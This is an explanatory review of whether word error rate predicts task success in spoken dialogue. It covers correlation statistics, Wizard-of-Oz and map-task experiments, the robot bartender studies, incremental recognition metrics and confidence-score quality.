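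Separate regression weights are hard to estimate for cues that vary together. When the camera lost a customer, for example, most of that customer's indicators went blank at once. Regression also cannot detect the influence of a cue that never varies, such as speech in this case, because no customer had spoken by this stage of the interaction. A researcher can avoid both problems by inventing cases. In *Information acquisition and cognitive processes during strategic decision-making* (Pizzo, Fosgaard and colleagues, 2022), scientists and students rated 30 imaginary research collaborations, each described by 16 attributes that varied at random. For transcripts, though, random combinations would include gibberish with a very high confidence score, and clerks may not treat that as they would a real transcript.

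The researcher can also ask people what they relied on. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, found such reports more reliable than psychologists had long believed, largely because of an influential paper in which Nisbett and Wilson suggested that people mostly make up their explanations afterwards. Participants made 100 choices between homes or films described by nine attributes, then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The reports correlated on average 0.80 and 0.86 with the weights inferred from their choices of homes, and 0.57 for films. People were less accurate in reporting how they had combined the attributes. A clerk's task also has no labelled list of attributes, and a clerk who guesses "Boston" from a garbled sentence may not know which word suggested it.

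### What can hide or create a correlation

Imagine a study of 20 dialogues in which the correlation between WER and the number of mistakes in the finished booking is 0.30. To find the range of true correlations compatible with this, the researcher can use Fisher's transformation, which turns a correlation *r* into a quantity with a roughly normal distribution:

$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad \text{standard error} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N-3}}$$

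Here *z* is 0.310 and the standard error is 1/√17, or 0.243. The 95% interval for *z* is 0.310 ± 1.96 × 0.243, or −0.166 to 0.785, which corresponds to correlations of about −0.16 to 0.66. WER might therefore predict mistakes strongly or not at all.

If the true correlation is 0.30, a study of 20 dialogues has only about a 25% chance of finding a statistically significant correlation. Raising that chance to 80% requires about 85 dialogues. With 20 dialogues, the observed correlation must reach about 0.44 to be significant, so any study of that size that finds a significant positive correlation will overstate the true one by nearly half or more.

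A researcher who suspects that WER doesn't matter needs an equivalence test, because a non-significant result isn't enough to conclude this. *Equivalence Tests*, a primer for psychologists, gives a version for correlations. The researcher decides in advance which correlations would be too small to matter, such as those between −0.30 and 0.30, then runs two tests to see whether the data rule out correlations of −0.30 or below and of 0.30 or above. For each test, the researcher multiplies the distance between the observed *z* and the *z* of the bound by √(*N* − 3). Both results must exceed 1.645.

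In the imaginary study, the data rule out a correlation of −0.30 (0.620 × √17 = 2.55) but not 0.30, which is the correlation the researcher observed. Even an observed correlation of zero would give only 0.310 × √17 = 1.28 on each side, which is too small to rule out either bound. So no result from 20 dialogues could show that the link is negligible by this standard. If the true correlation is zero, the researcher needs about 93 dialogues for an 80% chance of showing that the link is negligible, or about 850 with bounds of ±0.10. *Improved procedures and computer programs for equivalence assessment of correlation coefficients* adds that the usual test has inaccurate error rates when both the sample and the bounds are small.

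More dialogues won't help if the success measure is mostly noise. The reliability of a measure is the share of its variation that isn't random error. Spearman's attenuation formula relates the true correlation to the one a researcher can expect to observe:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_{\text{metric}} \times R_{\text{success}}}$$

If the true correlation is 0.60, WER has a reliability of 0.9, and the number of mistakes in a single booking has a reliability of 0.4, the expected observed correlation is 0.60 × √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.36.

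Measuring success more thoroughly is better than running the formula backwards to correct the correlation. Dividing the imaginary study's 0.30 by 0.6 raises it to 0.50, but also widens the interval to between −0.27 and 1.09, and no correlation can exceed 1. In a simulation for *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations*, where the true value was 0.80, corrected correlations ranged from 0.38 to 1.72. More thorough measurement could mean averaging four comparable bookings. By the Spearman–Brown formula, which *Power Contours* discusses, this would raise a reliability of 0.4 to 0.73, and the expected correlation would rise from 0.36 to 0.49.

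A narrow range of WERs also hides a correlation. Zimmermann, Klusmann and Hampe (2017), in *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test*, demonstrated the effect with 1,000 simulated applicants to a medical school. The entrance test correlated 0.57 with later success among all applicants but only 0.40 among the fifth who got in, even after adjustment for a second admission criterion. If the relation is a straight line with even scatter around it, and *k* is the standard deviation of WER in the study divided by its standard deviation in the full range, then

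$$r_{\text{narrow}} = \frac{k\,r_{\text{full}}}{\sqrt{1 - r_{\text{full}}^2 + k^2 r_{\text{full}}^2}}$$

With a full-range correlation of 0.60 and *k* = 0.25, the study would find a correlation of only 0.18. A researcher who compares only good modern recognisers could easily get a result this low. Conversely, comparing perfect transcripts with ones at 50% WER will produce a high correlation that is little help in choosing between recognisers at 6% and 8%. Reporting the slope, such as bookings lost per point of WER, is safer because, under the same assumptions, it doesn't depend on the range of WER tested.

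Pooling dialogues from different systems can even reverse a correlation. Suppose system A never checks what it heard, while system B has a worse recogniser but confirms every city:

| System | Calls | WER | Correct bookings |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Clearer half | 5% | 80% |
| A | Noisier half | 15% | 70% |
| B | Clearer half | 20% | 95% |
| B | Noisier half | 30% | 85% |

Within each system, success falls by ten points when WER rises by ten points. But across the four rows, WER and success have a positive correlation of 0.38, as if errors helped. This is Simpson's paradox. In *Simpson's paradox in psychological science*, Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues (2013) consider it more common than people think. The system term in the mixed model guards against it.

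### Correlations across systems and across utterances

Even without such a reversal, a researcher can get two different correlations from the same data. *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026) gives the usual definitions. For a system-level correlation, the researcher averages each system's metric and human scores over all the samples, then correlates the averages. For a sample-level correlation, the researcher correlates the systems' scores on each sample, then averages the correlations. Other researchers pool every pair of scores. A developer choosing a recogniser needs the system-level correlation. Someone looking for individual calls that went wrong needs a link between the metric and human performance at the level of the call or utterance.

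Averaging over many bookings reduces the effect of luck, so the correlation can be far stronger across systems than across single bookings. For example, if ten recognisers have WERs rising from 5% to 14% in one-point steps, and the share of bookings their clerks get right falls from 90% to 72% in two-point steps, the correlation across recognisers is a perfect −1. But if the researcher correlates the outcome of each booking, right or wrong, with the WER of the recogniser that produced the transcript, the correlation is only about −0.15.

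The system level has far fewer data points, however. *Human vs Automatic Metrics* (2018) compared automatic scores for computer-generated text with human ratings. Across sentences, every correlation was significant, ranging from 0.49 to 0.73. Across systems, only one correlation between an automatic score and a human rating was significant. Wang, Su and Xiong's three recognisers ranked in the same order on WER and on correct commands, but two unrelated rankings of three systems match by chance one time in six.

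Research on metrics for automatic summaries has run into the same problem. *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics using Resampling Methods* (2021) repeatedly resampled the data, recalculated the correlation each time, and found wide confidence intervals. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (2022) narrowed them by computing the automatic scores on the whole test set rather than only on the summaries that people had judged. A speech researcher can do the same, since WER is easy to compute once the reference transcripts exist. But this reduces only the uncertainty from the choice of recordings, and a researcher comparing three recognisers still has only three data points.

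Researchers can get more data points by tuning one recogniser to many different word error rates (WERs), as Munteanu and colleagues did, but the result may not hold for a recogniser with a different pattern of errors.

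## Dialogues conducted through a speech recogniser

In the most direct outcome tests, two people work on a task together, one speaking and the other working from the recogniser's transcript. Listeners in ordinary conversation often give no sign that they have missed something, so researchers can't tell from recordings alone what they understood. In these experiments, researchers have both the speaker's words and the text the other person read.

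The design comes from the Wizard-of-Oz study, in which a hidden person plays part or all of a machine. That person usually hears the user perfectly, which removes the speech recognition errors that matter here.

### Finding the way across a campus

Skantze, in *Exploring Human Error Handling Strategies* (2003), paired 16 Swedish speakers as users and operators. The user had to get from one department to another on a simulated campus, but could see only a small area of the map. The map turned with the user, so the user couldn't say "north" and had to describe landmarks. The operator could see the whole map but not the user's position, and gave directions by voice. The user's speech reached the operator only as a transcript, with darker type for words that the recogniser had scored as more likely to be correct. Both knew about the arrangement.

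Eight pairs attempted five routes each, producing 40 dialogues and 736 user utterances. Word error rate (WER) was about 42%, partly because users spoke freely to a recogniser with a vocabulary of only about 350 words. The pairs still solved 80% of the tasks within the ten-minute limit.

A later account of the same experiment, *Exploring non-understanding recovery*, classifies each utterance by how the operator understood it. Operators fully understood more than half of the utterances. When they didn't, they usually realised it, and they very rarely continued with a wrong interpretation. Recognition errors were also unevenly spread, so many utterances were recognised far more accurately than the average suggests.

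Operators responded to unintelligible transcripts in three ways, about equally often:

- They signalled the problem, for example by asking the user to repeat the utterance.
- They gave the next direction anyway ("Now, walk around the wooden house"), which gave a user who was somewhere else a chance to object.
- They asked a new question about the user's position. One user said "I pass the wooden house now", which the recogniser turned into "yes crossing address now". The operator simply asked whether the user could see a restaurant sign.

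Questions about position led to the best recovery. After them, operators failed to understand the next utterance significantly less often than usual, and partly understood it more often. The other two responses made no significant difference. Replies to the questions averaged 8.6 words, compared with 7.4 after a signalled problem and 6.4 after a new direction, so shorter answers don't explain the improvement. Skantze's explanation is that a specific question keeps the reply within the recogniser's vocabulary and helps the operator interpret the output.

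However, the operators chose their own responses, and may have asked about position mainly when they already had a good idea of where the user was. *Exploring non-understanding recovery* also describes an experiment by Bohus and Rudnicky that avoids this problem, because their room-booking system chose at random among ten responses to utterances it hadn't understood. Moving on to a different question had the highest recovery rate.

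After each route, users rated from 0 to 6 how well they had done. Skantze tried to predict the ratings from the time taken, the length of the path, WER, the number of non-understandings and the number of times the operator used each of the three responses. Only the time taken and the number of times the operator signalled non-understanding contributed, and together they explained 56% of the variation in ratings. Ratings were lower when the dialogue took longer, and 0.56 points lower for each such signal. WER and the total number of non-understandings did not contribute. In interviews, users generally said that the operator had almost always understood them.

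This is weaker evidence against WER than it looks, because time was in the same regression. If recognition errors make a dialogue longer, and users dislike long dialogues, time will account for the effect of the errors, leaving WER little to explain. The ratings also measure what users thought of their performance, which may differ from how they actually did. 40 dialogues from eight pairs provide less information than 40 from different people would.

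### Sixteen dictated routes

Schneider (2012) directly compared WER with task results in *Intrinsic and extrinsic component evaluation in interactive multilingual speech applications*. She used the map task, in which an instructor describes a route to a follower whose map has most of the same landmarks but no route. Eight pairs of German speakers did four routes each, two by telephone and two through dictation software. In the 16 recogniser dialogues, the instructor dictated, watched the text appear and sent it, but could not correct it by typing. The follower read the text and replied aloud.

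A follower can pass every landmark on the correct side and still draw a line some distance from the original. Schneider therefore gave points for moving around each landmark in the right directions and subtracted points for going around the wrong ones. She also recorded how long each dialogue took and how many words each person spoke.

She also tested five alternatives to WER, because some errors that raise WER sharply would hardly bother a reader. For example, the recogniser always split "Indianerzelt", the German for "tepee", into "Indianer Zelt", which counts as two errors in one word, or a WER of 200%. Her alternatives counted errors in syllables, in characters, or in a phonetic code that treats similar-sounding letters as the same. The character and phonetic versions each had a variant that ignored spaces.

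These are the correlations across the 16 dialogues:

| Error rate | Completion time | Route score | Instructor's words ÷ follower's words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words (WER) | 0.04 | −0.15 | −0.44 |
| Syllables | −0.10 | −0.26 | −0.36 |
| Characters | −0.18 | −0.31 | −0.21 |
| Characters, ignoring spaces | −0.20 | −0.29 | −0.22 |
| Phonetic code | 0.02 | −0.17 | −0.39 |
| Phonetic code, ignoring spaces | −0.23 | −0.31 | −0.17 |

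None of these is statistically significant. Schneider counted the stronger correlations with time as evidence for some of the new metrics, but those correlations have the wrong sign. They would be positive if errors slowed people down, but here more errors went with shorter dialogues.

She and two colleagues published the experiment in 2014 and concluded that the metrics did not correlate with human performance, but sixteen dialogues are too few to establish that. The correlation between WER and time was 0.04, with a 95% confidence interval of −0.46 to 0.53 by Fisher's transformation. The correlation for route scores was −0.15, with an interval of −0.60 to 0.37.

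The result for time also depends heavily on two dialogues. The one with the lowest WER, 11%, took 1,308 seconds, and its instructor dictated 923 words. The one with the highest, 48%, took only 326 seconds. Without these two, the correlation between WER and time would be 0.51 instead of 0.04. This makes the near-zero correlation unreliable, though it isn't a reason to discard the two dialogues. The 326-second dialogue also had one of the worst route scores, 38%, although it would rank among the best on time alone.

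Differences between the pairs added a lot of noise. Even by telephone, one pair needed 1,194 seconds for its two routes and another needed 288. Schneider also did not assign the error rates, which depended on who was speaking and what they said.

The clearest difference was between the recogniser and the telephone. Dialogues averaged 735 seconds with the recogniser and 305 by telephone, although some of the extra time was spent recognising and reading the text. Route scores differed much less. Averaged over the four maps, followers earned 71% of the available points with the recogniser and 78% by telephone, and they scored higher with the recogniser on two of the maps.

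Haravon (2002, *Discourse and hearing loss*) found something similar when six pairs, each with one deaf and one hearing person, did the map task. Route scores didn't differ significantly between face-to-face conversation, captions from a human transcriber and text from a recogniser. But the recogniser's text was less accurate than the human captions, and the pairs took significantly longer with it. With only six pairs, the study could easily have missed a real difference in route scores.

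### Errors at controlled rates

To measure the effect of WER itself, a researcher has to be able to control it. *A Framework for Dialogue Data Collection with a Simulated ASR Channel* (Stuttle, Williams and Young, 2004) describes a simulated recogniser built for this purpose. A typist transcribes the user's speech, but both the user and the person helping them, the wizard, believe that a recogniser is doing it. Software then converts the typed words into speech sounds, swaps some of them for sounds that people or machines might confuse with them, and finds plausible word sequences that fit the altered sounds. The wizard sees the result on a screen. Changing the software's settings raises or lowers WER.

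Stuttle and colleagues checked their simulated errors on requests for air-travel information by measuring how much of each request's content a program could still extract. The simulated errors did slightly less damage than a real recogniser's errors at similar WERs. Deleting, inserting and replacing words at random did much more damage. Garbling words at random is therefore likely to exaggerate the harm a given WER does in practice, at least when a program is extracting the content.

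*Characterizing Task-Oriented Dialog using a Simulated ASR Channel* (Williams and Young, 2004) used the system to record 144 dialogues about a fictitious town. Users had tasks such as finding a suitable hotel or planning a day out, and the wizard had the information they needed.

| WER per turn | Dialogues | Wizards | Tasks completed within the time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 24 | 2 | 83% |
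| 32% | 48 | 4 | 83% |
| 46% | 48 | 4 | 77% |
| 63% | 24 | 2 | 42% |

A WER of 32% had no visible effect on task completion, but an increase from 46% to 63% nearly halved completion. Because the relation isn't linear, both the correlation and the slope depend on which WERs a researcher tests.

Only two wizards worked at the highest error level, so part of the drop could be due to those two people. Completing a task also didn't guarantee a correct answer. Williams and Young point out that users could not tell whether the information they received was right.

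The wizards' understanding got worse in the same way, though. At 32% and 46% WER, they accepted a wrong interpretation without noticing in 5–15% of turns. At 63% WER, they did so in 30% of turns and interpreted only 35% of turns fully or partly correctly.

Wizards also took more initiative as WER rose, mainly to check that they had understood, for example by asking the user to repeat something or stating what they thought the user meant. This extra checking may explain how completion held up at 32% WER.

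The best way to recover also depended on the error rate. At 46% WER, wizards who knew they had a problem were more likely to understand the next turn fully if they asked a question about the task than if they tried to repair the misunderstanding directly. This agrees with Skantze's result. At 63%, questions about the task led to more misunderstandings that nobody flagged. A plausible reason is that a wizard who can make out almost nothing will often base the next question on a wrong guess. Users seldom corrected the wizard. Even after a misunderstanding that the wizard had missed, they explicitly signalled trouble in at most about a fifth of turns.

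Williams and Young also tried to predict user satisfaction. Across all the dialogues, the best models included task completion, the number of turns and the share of unnoticed misunderstandings, but not WER. As with Skantze's regression, WER may have affected satisfaction through these other measures. But the result makes sense, because a garbled word does less harm if the reader can tell it is garbled. Williams and Young gave roughly this reason for thinking that unnoticed misunderstandings were a better measure of understanding than WER alone.

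### Why dictation provokes more questions

The task also affects how people deal with missing words. In two experiments, Schlangen and Fernández used noise instead of a recogniser. Pairs talked over an audio line while a program replaced about 10% of one person's speech with noise at random points, so the other person couldn't hear those parts.

In *Speaking through a noisy channel* (2007), Schlangen and Fernández had one person dictate sentences, idioms and strings of numbers for another to type. About 29% of the bursts of noise led to a clarification request, such as "Word or verbs?" In the puzzle task in their *Beyond Repair* (2007), one person placed the pieces by following the other's instructions, and only 28 of the 561 utterances that contained noise (5%) led to a request.

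In dictation the exact words are the task, so a missing word has to be recovered. Even within the dictation experiment, people asked about the noise 30% of the time when it fell on material they had to type, but only 1.2% of the time when it fell elsewhere. In the puzzle, the listener could try a piece to see if it fitted, or wait for a better description. Asking also meant interrupting the speaker. Noise in the last utterance before the listener's turn prompted a request 8.3% of the time, compared with 0.9% for noise one utterance earlier. Schlangen and Fernández suggest that listeners didn't think the missing information was worth an interruption.

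Pairs with noise took an average of 1,130 seconds to finish the puzzle, compared with 618 seconds for pairs without it. Only 57% of moves in the noisy dialogues succeeded, compared with 89% in the others. The pairs with noise spent the extra time mainly on correcting misplaced pieces, not on asking about words. These figures come from only nine usable recordings, but the differences were statistically significant.

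A researcher therefore can't judge how much people missed by counting how often they asked for a repeat. The puzzle result also doesn't fit the idea that people cope with any moderate error rate. Replacing 10% of the speech with noise did considerable damage, even though 10% sounds mild beside Skantze's WER of 42%. The two percentages measure different things, however, so they aren't directly comparable.

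### Resilient people or a bad metric?

A defender of WER could object that people compensate for recognition errors. If readers work out what the speaker meant, or ask again until they know, the task will succeed with either a good recogniser or a mediocre one. If task success doesn't vary with WER, the reason may therefore be that people recover from errors, rather than that the metric is bad.

There is good evidence that people work around recognition errors. The office map in Schneider's experiment included a stapler, and the recogniser never got the German word for it, "Tacker", right. It produced "Acker" (field), "Hacker" and "Tanker", among others. All the instructors found another way to refer to the stapler, and all the followers drew the route around it correctly.

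Compensating for recognition errors can raise the success rate that an outcome test measures. Suppose an airline's clerk needs the caller's destination, and the recogniser gets it wrong with probability *e* each time the caller says it. The clerk always notices the error and can ask up to two more times. The clerk gets the destination with probability 1 − *e*³, and the caller has to say it 1 + *e* + *e*² times on average.

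| Chance of error each time (*e*) | Clerk gets the destination | Average number of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.9% | 1.11 |
| 30% | 97.3% | 1.39 |
| 50% | 87.5% | 1.75 |
| 70% | 65.7% | 2.19 |

As *e* rises from 10% to 30%, success hardly changes, but callers have to repeat themselves more. Success falls quickly only when the clerk starts to run out of attempts. Williams and Young's completion rates follow much the same pattern. Success also depends heavily on the clerk noticing errors. If the clerk notices only half of them, success at *e* = 30% drops from 97% to 82%.

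If compensation explains the flat results, people should have to work harder as WER rises. Williams and Young's wizards did, but the evidence from Schneider's dialogues is weaker. Completion time was almost unrelated to WER. Followers tended to do a larger share of the talking when WER was high (the −0.44 in the table of correlations), as they would if taking over from an instructor they couldn't follow, but that correlation could easily be due to chance.

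WER remains a poor predictor of success even where people clearly do compensate for recognition errors. If an airline wants to know how many bookings a new recogniser will produce, the answer depends on real callers and clerks, who will compensate. If cutting the error rate from 30% to 10% raises successful bookings by less than three percentage points, WER exaggerates the benefit, whatever the reason. A metric meant to predict the outcome has to take account of what people do about errors.

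The objection is still a reason to measure time or effort as well as completion, since WER might predict those costs well.

The reply also applies only where the same kind of person will read the transcripts. In Skantze's and Williams and Young's experiments, a person reads them in place of a dialogue system. People can draw on the map, the conversation so far and their general knowledge of what someone is likely to say next. *Embedded Wizardry*, by Passonneau, Epstein and colleagues, found that predictions from context could resolve noisy transcripts. A program that is worse at this than a person would start to fail at a lower WER.

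A metric that only compares a transcript with a reference can't easily account for how people compensate for errors. Schneider tried to do this with character and phonetic error rates, which give less weight to the small errors that readers see through. But these rates would still count every failed attempt at "Tacker", even though the instructor then described the stapler in other words. Counting unnoticed misunderstandings comes closer, though to do that Williams and Young had to run the dialogues with people and classify the wizards' turns one by one, which is the kind of work that using WER avoids.

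## Which recogniser information people use

The operators in Skantze's campus experiment rarely acted on a wrong interpretation, so they must have been able to tell which words to distrust. Besides the recognised words, they had the conversation so far, a map, and shading that reflected the recogniser's confidence, but recordings of the dialogues don't show which of these they relied on.

### Spotting the wrong words

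To find out, Skantze ran a second experiment, described in *Early error detection on word level*. It used 60 exchanges from four of the campus dialogues with above-average word error rates (WERs). Half the words in the recogniser's output were wrong. Eight judges with some experience of speech technology read the output and deleted the words they thought were errors.

A judge's score was the share of words in the output that the judge classified correctly. Suppose the recogniser returns "I want to go to Austin on Monday" when the caller said "Boston". A judge who deletes only "Austin" gets 8 out of 8, and one who also deletes "on" gets 7 out of 8. A judge who deleted every word, or none, would score 50% on average. Words that the recogniser left out don't affect the score, because the judge has nothing to delete.

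Each judge worked through all four dialogues with a different amount of context for each: none, the operator's previous utterance, the whole dialogue so far, or the whole dialogue and the map. The judges assessed every transcript three times, first as plain text, then with doubtful words in lighter grey, and then with the recogniser's five most likely transcripts.

Shading improved the scores, and the five transcripts improved them further. The operator's previous utterance also helped, but the rest of the dialogue and the map made no detectable difference. When Skantze split the utterances by WER, the previous utterance helped only with the half with more recognition errors. The correct words in a better transcript may provide enough context by themselves.

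The evidence on context is more reliable than the evidence on shading and alternatives. Skantze varied the order of the context levels from judge to judge, but every judge saw the plain text first and the list of alternatives last. Some of the improvement with shading and alternatives may therefore come from reading the same sentence a second and third time.

It is also odd that the list helped, because the shading should already have conveyed most of the same information. A word that changes from one alternative to the next is uncertain, and usually has a low confidence score too. Skantze suggests that people may find it easier to notice a changing word than to interpret a shade of grey. If so, the study partly measured how well the screen presented the information, and a better display of the confidence scores might have helped just as much.

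Skantze also trained two programs to find wrong words in a larger set of 4,470 words, of which 73.2% were correct. One program classified 77.3% of the test words correctly using confidence scores alone, 81.4% using the words and their neighbours without confidence scores, and 85.1% using all of this and some facts about the preceding dialogue. The text itself therefore contained much of the evidence about errors.

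Readers can use that evidence too. They can see at once that "Yes crossing address now", a transcript from the campus experiment, looks wrong, but nothing in "I want to go to Austin on Monday" would make them suspect an error.

### Guessing what the speaker could have meant

Readers can also compare a garbled transcript with what the speaker might plausibly have said. Passonneau, Epstein and colleagues studied this with requests for library books in *Learning about Voice Search for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2010). Seven students took turns as the user, who asked for a book by its title, and the wizard, who could not hear the user. The wizard read the recogniser's text and used it to search a catalogue of 71,166 titles. The search ranked titles by how closely their spelling matched the text. The wizard could then choose a title firmly or tentatively, ask a question, or give up.

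The average WER was 71%. In one example, the recogniser's text was "roll dwell", and the search returned *Cromwell*, *Robert Lowell* and the correct title, *Road to Wealth*. The transcript contains none of that title's three words, so the WER is 100%, but it resembled the title enough for the search to find it. Over 4,172 requests, all seven wizards were likely to identify the right title when the search results included it. In an earlier pilot, *Help Me Understand You*, people with a large database of titles were also remarkably good at interpreting poor recognition.

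How well people perform at a given WER therefore depends on how many possible answers there are and how similar they sound. Someone picking a title from a short list can manage with a transcript that would be useless for dictation.

### What the bartenders ignored

People also disregard much of a system's recogniser output. In the 2015 bartender study, Loth and colleagues analysed 29 participants who worked from recorded output of a real robot's recognisers. The participants saw one update at a time and had unlimited time to respond.

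As described earlier, two vision indicators explained the decision to greet a customer almost as well as all the indicators together. Once customers began to order, participants turned to the speech recogniser. In a regression for the decision to serve a drink, its output alone gave an R² of 0.256, compared with 0.269 for all the indicators. This version of R² can't reach 1 for a yes-or-no decision, so it is better for comparing models than for judging how much of people's behaviour a model explains. The speech output accounted for 29% of the time participants spent looking at a customer's indicators when serving them a drink, compared with 2% when greeting them.

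However, the regression provides little evidence of how accurate the transcript had to be. It distinguished only between silence, a greeting and an order, so it mainly confirms that people wait for an order before serving a drink.

The confidence scores are more informative. Orders that participants served had an average confidence of 60%, compared with 29% for those they didn't serve straight away. The real robot's threshold was 80%. Loth and colleagues recommend lowering it to about 50%, because people completed orders in fewer turns than the robot did.

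One reason to doubt this recommendation is that the recorded customers couldn't object to a mistake. When participants asked for a repetition, they often named the drink they thought they had read ("A coke for you?"). But the customer on the recording was answering the robot's request for an order, not the participant's question, and usually just repeated the order. Participants took the repetition as a yes and served the drink, even when the recogniser's confidence was still low.

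Also, the results count how many drinks participants served (172 in 174 trials), not how many matched what the customer ordered. A lower threshold will certainly make service quicker, but the study doesn't show how many wrong drinks it would cause.

Ignoring information sometimes helped. Because of a technical fault, the face-direction indicator never showed a customer facing the bar, but participants greeted customers anyway. In 31% of servings, the cameras had lost sight of the customer, but participants carried on and served the drink. The real robot had broken off the conversation when this happened and treated the customer as a new arrival.

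### Acting before the sentence is finished

In their later experiment, reported in *Confidence in uncertainty*, Loth, Jettka and colleagues (2018) used a live robot and live customers. The recogniser was incremental, meaning it produced guesses while the customer was still speaking and revised them as more speech came in. Sixteen participants completed 192 trials. In half the trials they saw only final transcripts, always marked as fully certain. In the other half they also saw the early guesses, with their actual confidence scores.

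Customers either asked about the menu or ordered a drink. Listing the three available drinks at the wrong moment did little harm, but the robot couldn't take back a drink once it had started serving. When participants could see the early guesses, they read an average of 1.8 guesses before answering a question and 3.4 before serving a single drink. They also checked before 62 of 165 servings by asking something like "A coke for you?"

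This is what one would expect from people weighing the cost of a mistake. Suppose a guess is correct with probability *p*, acting on a wrong guess costs *C* seconds, and asking a question costs *q* seconds and always settles the matter. Acting immediately is better on average if

$$(1-p)\,C < q, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > 1 - \frac{q}{C}$$

If a question takes 5 seconds and a wrong drink wastes 60, the bartender should be at least 92% sure of the order before serving. If an unwanted recital of the menu wastes only 6 seconds, the bartender need only be 17% sure that the customer wants to hear it. By this calculation, the 50% threshold recommended in the earlier study makes sense only if a wrong drink wastes twice as much time as a question takes. Skantze developed a fuller model of this kind for a navigation system, described in *Summary and discussion*, which measured effort by the number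 of syllables that the user and the system had to say.

However, questions also called for a spoken answer, while orders called for a physical action. Loth and colleagues point out that after the last guess they read, participants responded about as quickly to single orders (3.0 seconds) as to questions (3.4 seconds). This suggests that they spent the extra time before serving on gathering evidence. A more direct test would have been to let participants take drinks back in some trials and see whether they served sooner.

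Participants served 93% of drinks correctly when they saw only final transcripts, but 73% when they also saw the recogniser's early guesses. Loth and colleagues scored the servings against the recogniser's output, not the customer's words. If the recogniser turned an order for juice into two waters, serving two waters counted as correct. More misheard orders alone therefore can't explain the drop. Participants may have acted on guesses that the recogniser later revised, or lost track of the changing text.

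The size of the drop is uncertain because one mistake in a trial made every drink in that trial count as wrong. The 57 drinks that didn't count as correct came from only 24 trials.

The display may also have caused some of the mistakes. The recogniser revised its guesses faster than people can read, so Loth and colleagues kept each new guess on screen for at least 1.5 seconds before adding the next. A fifth guess would appear at least 6 seconds after the first, so participants who saw the early guesses could still be waiting for a final transcript that the recogniser had already produced.

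The delay may have hidden a gain in speed as well. When the customer ordered one drink without first asking a question, the first drink took about 30 seconds with final transcripts and 29 seconds with early guesses. Loth and colleagues estimate that early guesses could save a second or two at normal speed, because they arrive that much sooner and participants responded about equally fast after the first useful guess in both conditions. But they measured response times only in trials without serving errors, which excludes trials where participants made mistakes by acting too hastily.

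Two members of the research team played all the customers from scripts and were told to wait patiently. The recogniser accepted only sentences that suited a bar. These restrictions made the experiment manageable, but a real customer might have left during the delays or asked for something unexpected. The limited vocabulary also gave customers no way to sort out a wrong serving, so such mistakes always ended the interaction, which made them more serious than they would be in most bars.

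### Measuring speed and revisions

WER is normally calculated on the final transcript, so it doesn't measure when the words appeared or how often they changed. Loth and colleagues note that a conventional recogniser typically takes about 1.6 seconds to produce its final transcript, whereas people usually start replying within a quarter of a second of the other person finishing. Baumann (2016) cites studies in which users found dialogue systems that process speech incrementally more natural and more satisfying. But Selfridge, Arizmendi and colleagues point out in *Stability and Accuracy in Incremental Speech Recognition* that incremental output is unstable, because the recogniser often revises it as it receives more speech.

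Suppose a caller takes four seconds to ask for a flight to Boston. Recogniser A leaves the destination blank for three seconds and then displays "Boston". Recogniser B displays "Austin" after one second and changes it to "Boston" after two. If both final transcripts are perfect, both recognisers have a WER of zero, but a clerk who starts searching for flights after one second will have no destination from A and the wrong one from B.

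Baumann, Atterer and Schlangen (2009), in *Assessing and Improving the Performance of Speech Recognition for Incremental Systems*, proposed measuring such differences by how accurate the partial transcripts were, how quickly the recogniser identified each word and how many words it later withdrew. A developer can reduce the number of withdrawn words by holding each word back until it is less likely to change, but this delays the transcript.

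One of their later measures combines timing with errors in meaning. In *Evaluating the Potential Utility of ASR N-Best Lists*, Baumann, Buß and colleagues gave each slot, such as the destination, an error score at every moment *t* of an utterance that lasts *t*<sub>max</sub>:

$$e(t) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the slot is correct} \\ 1 & \text{if the slot is wrong} \\ \alpha\, t/t_{\max} & \text{if the slot is blank} \end{cases}$$

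A blank adds almost no error at the start, when the caller may not have mentioned the city yet, and more towards the end. The constant α, between 0 and 1, sets how bad a blank is compared with a wrong answer. If α is 0.5, the average error over the four seconds is 0.14 for recogniser A and 0.27 for recogniser B. B displays the right city a second earlier than A, but its error is higher because it also displays the wrong one for a second.

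Whether A is better depends on what the clerk does in that second. The wrong city may do no harm if the clerk only looks up flights, but it might if the clerk charges the caller's card, so a single value of α can't cover both cases.

Baumann and colleagues tested whether using a recogniser's alternative guesses, as well as its top one, would let a program understand people sooner. Eleven people described puzzle pieces to what they thought was a computer, producing 255 utterances. Using only the top guess, the program first identified the right piece 51% of the way through an utterance on average. When the researchers counted the piece as identified if any of up to 200 alternatives led to it, the average fell to 41%. But the average number of changes to the program's interpretations rose from 256 to 39,368 per utterance.

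The earlier identification is also only a potential gain. There were just 12 pieces, so the right one could appear among the alternatives before there was good reason to choose it.

They also had the program use whichever alternative had the lowest WER at each moment. This lowered the WER, but the program understood the descriptions no better than with the top guess. The recogniser was poor, with a WER of 62% on complete utterances, and the listener was a program, so people might have benefited more.

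*Evaluating Automatic Speech Recognition in an Incremental Setting* (Whetten, 2023) compared six more recent recognisers on WER, delay and revisions, and proposed counting "revokes per second". Local recognisers were generally faster and made fewer revisions than cloud-based ones. A developer could use these figures to choose a recogniser for live conversation, but they don't show how many revisions a person can tolerate before making mistakes.

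### How good are the confidence scores?

Someone deciding whether to act or ask a question needs confidence scores that separate correct words from wrong ones. Two recognisers with the same WER can differ greatly in how well their scores do this.

Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann measured this for nine recognisers in *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces*, using 90 three-minute English recordings. The last column of the table gives the area under the curve (AUC), which is roughly the chance that a randomly chosen wrong word has a lower confidence score than a randomly chosen correct one. An AUC of 0.5 means the scores separate wrong words from correct ones no better than chance, and 1 means they separate them perfectly.

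| Recogniser | WER | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Speechmatics | 5% | 0.80 |
| AssemblyAI | 6% | 0.78 |
| Amazon | 8% | 0.87 |
| Rev AI | 8% | 0.87 |
| Whisper | 8% | 0.83 |
| Deepgram | 12% | 0.86 |
| SpeechText.AI | 13% | 0.69 |
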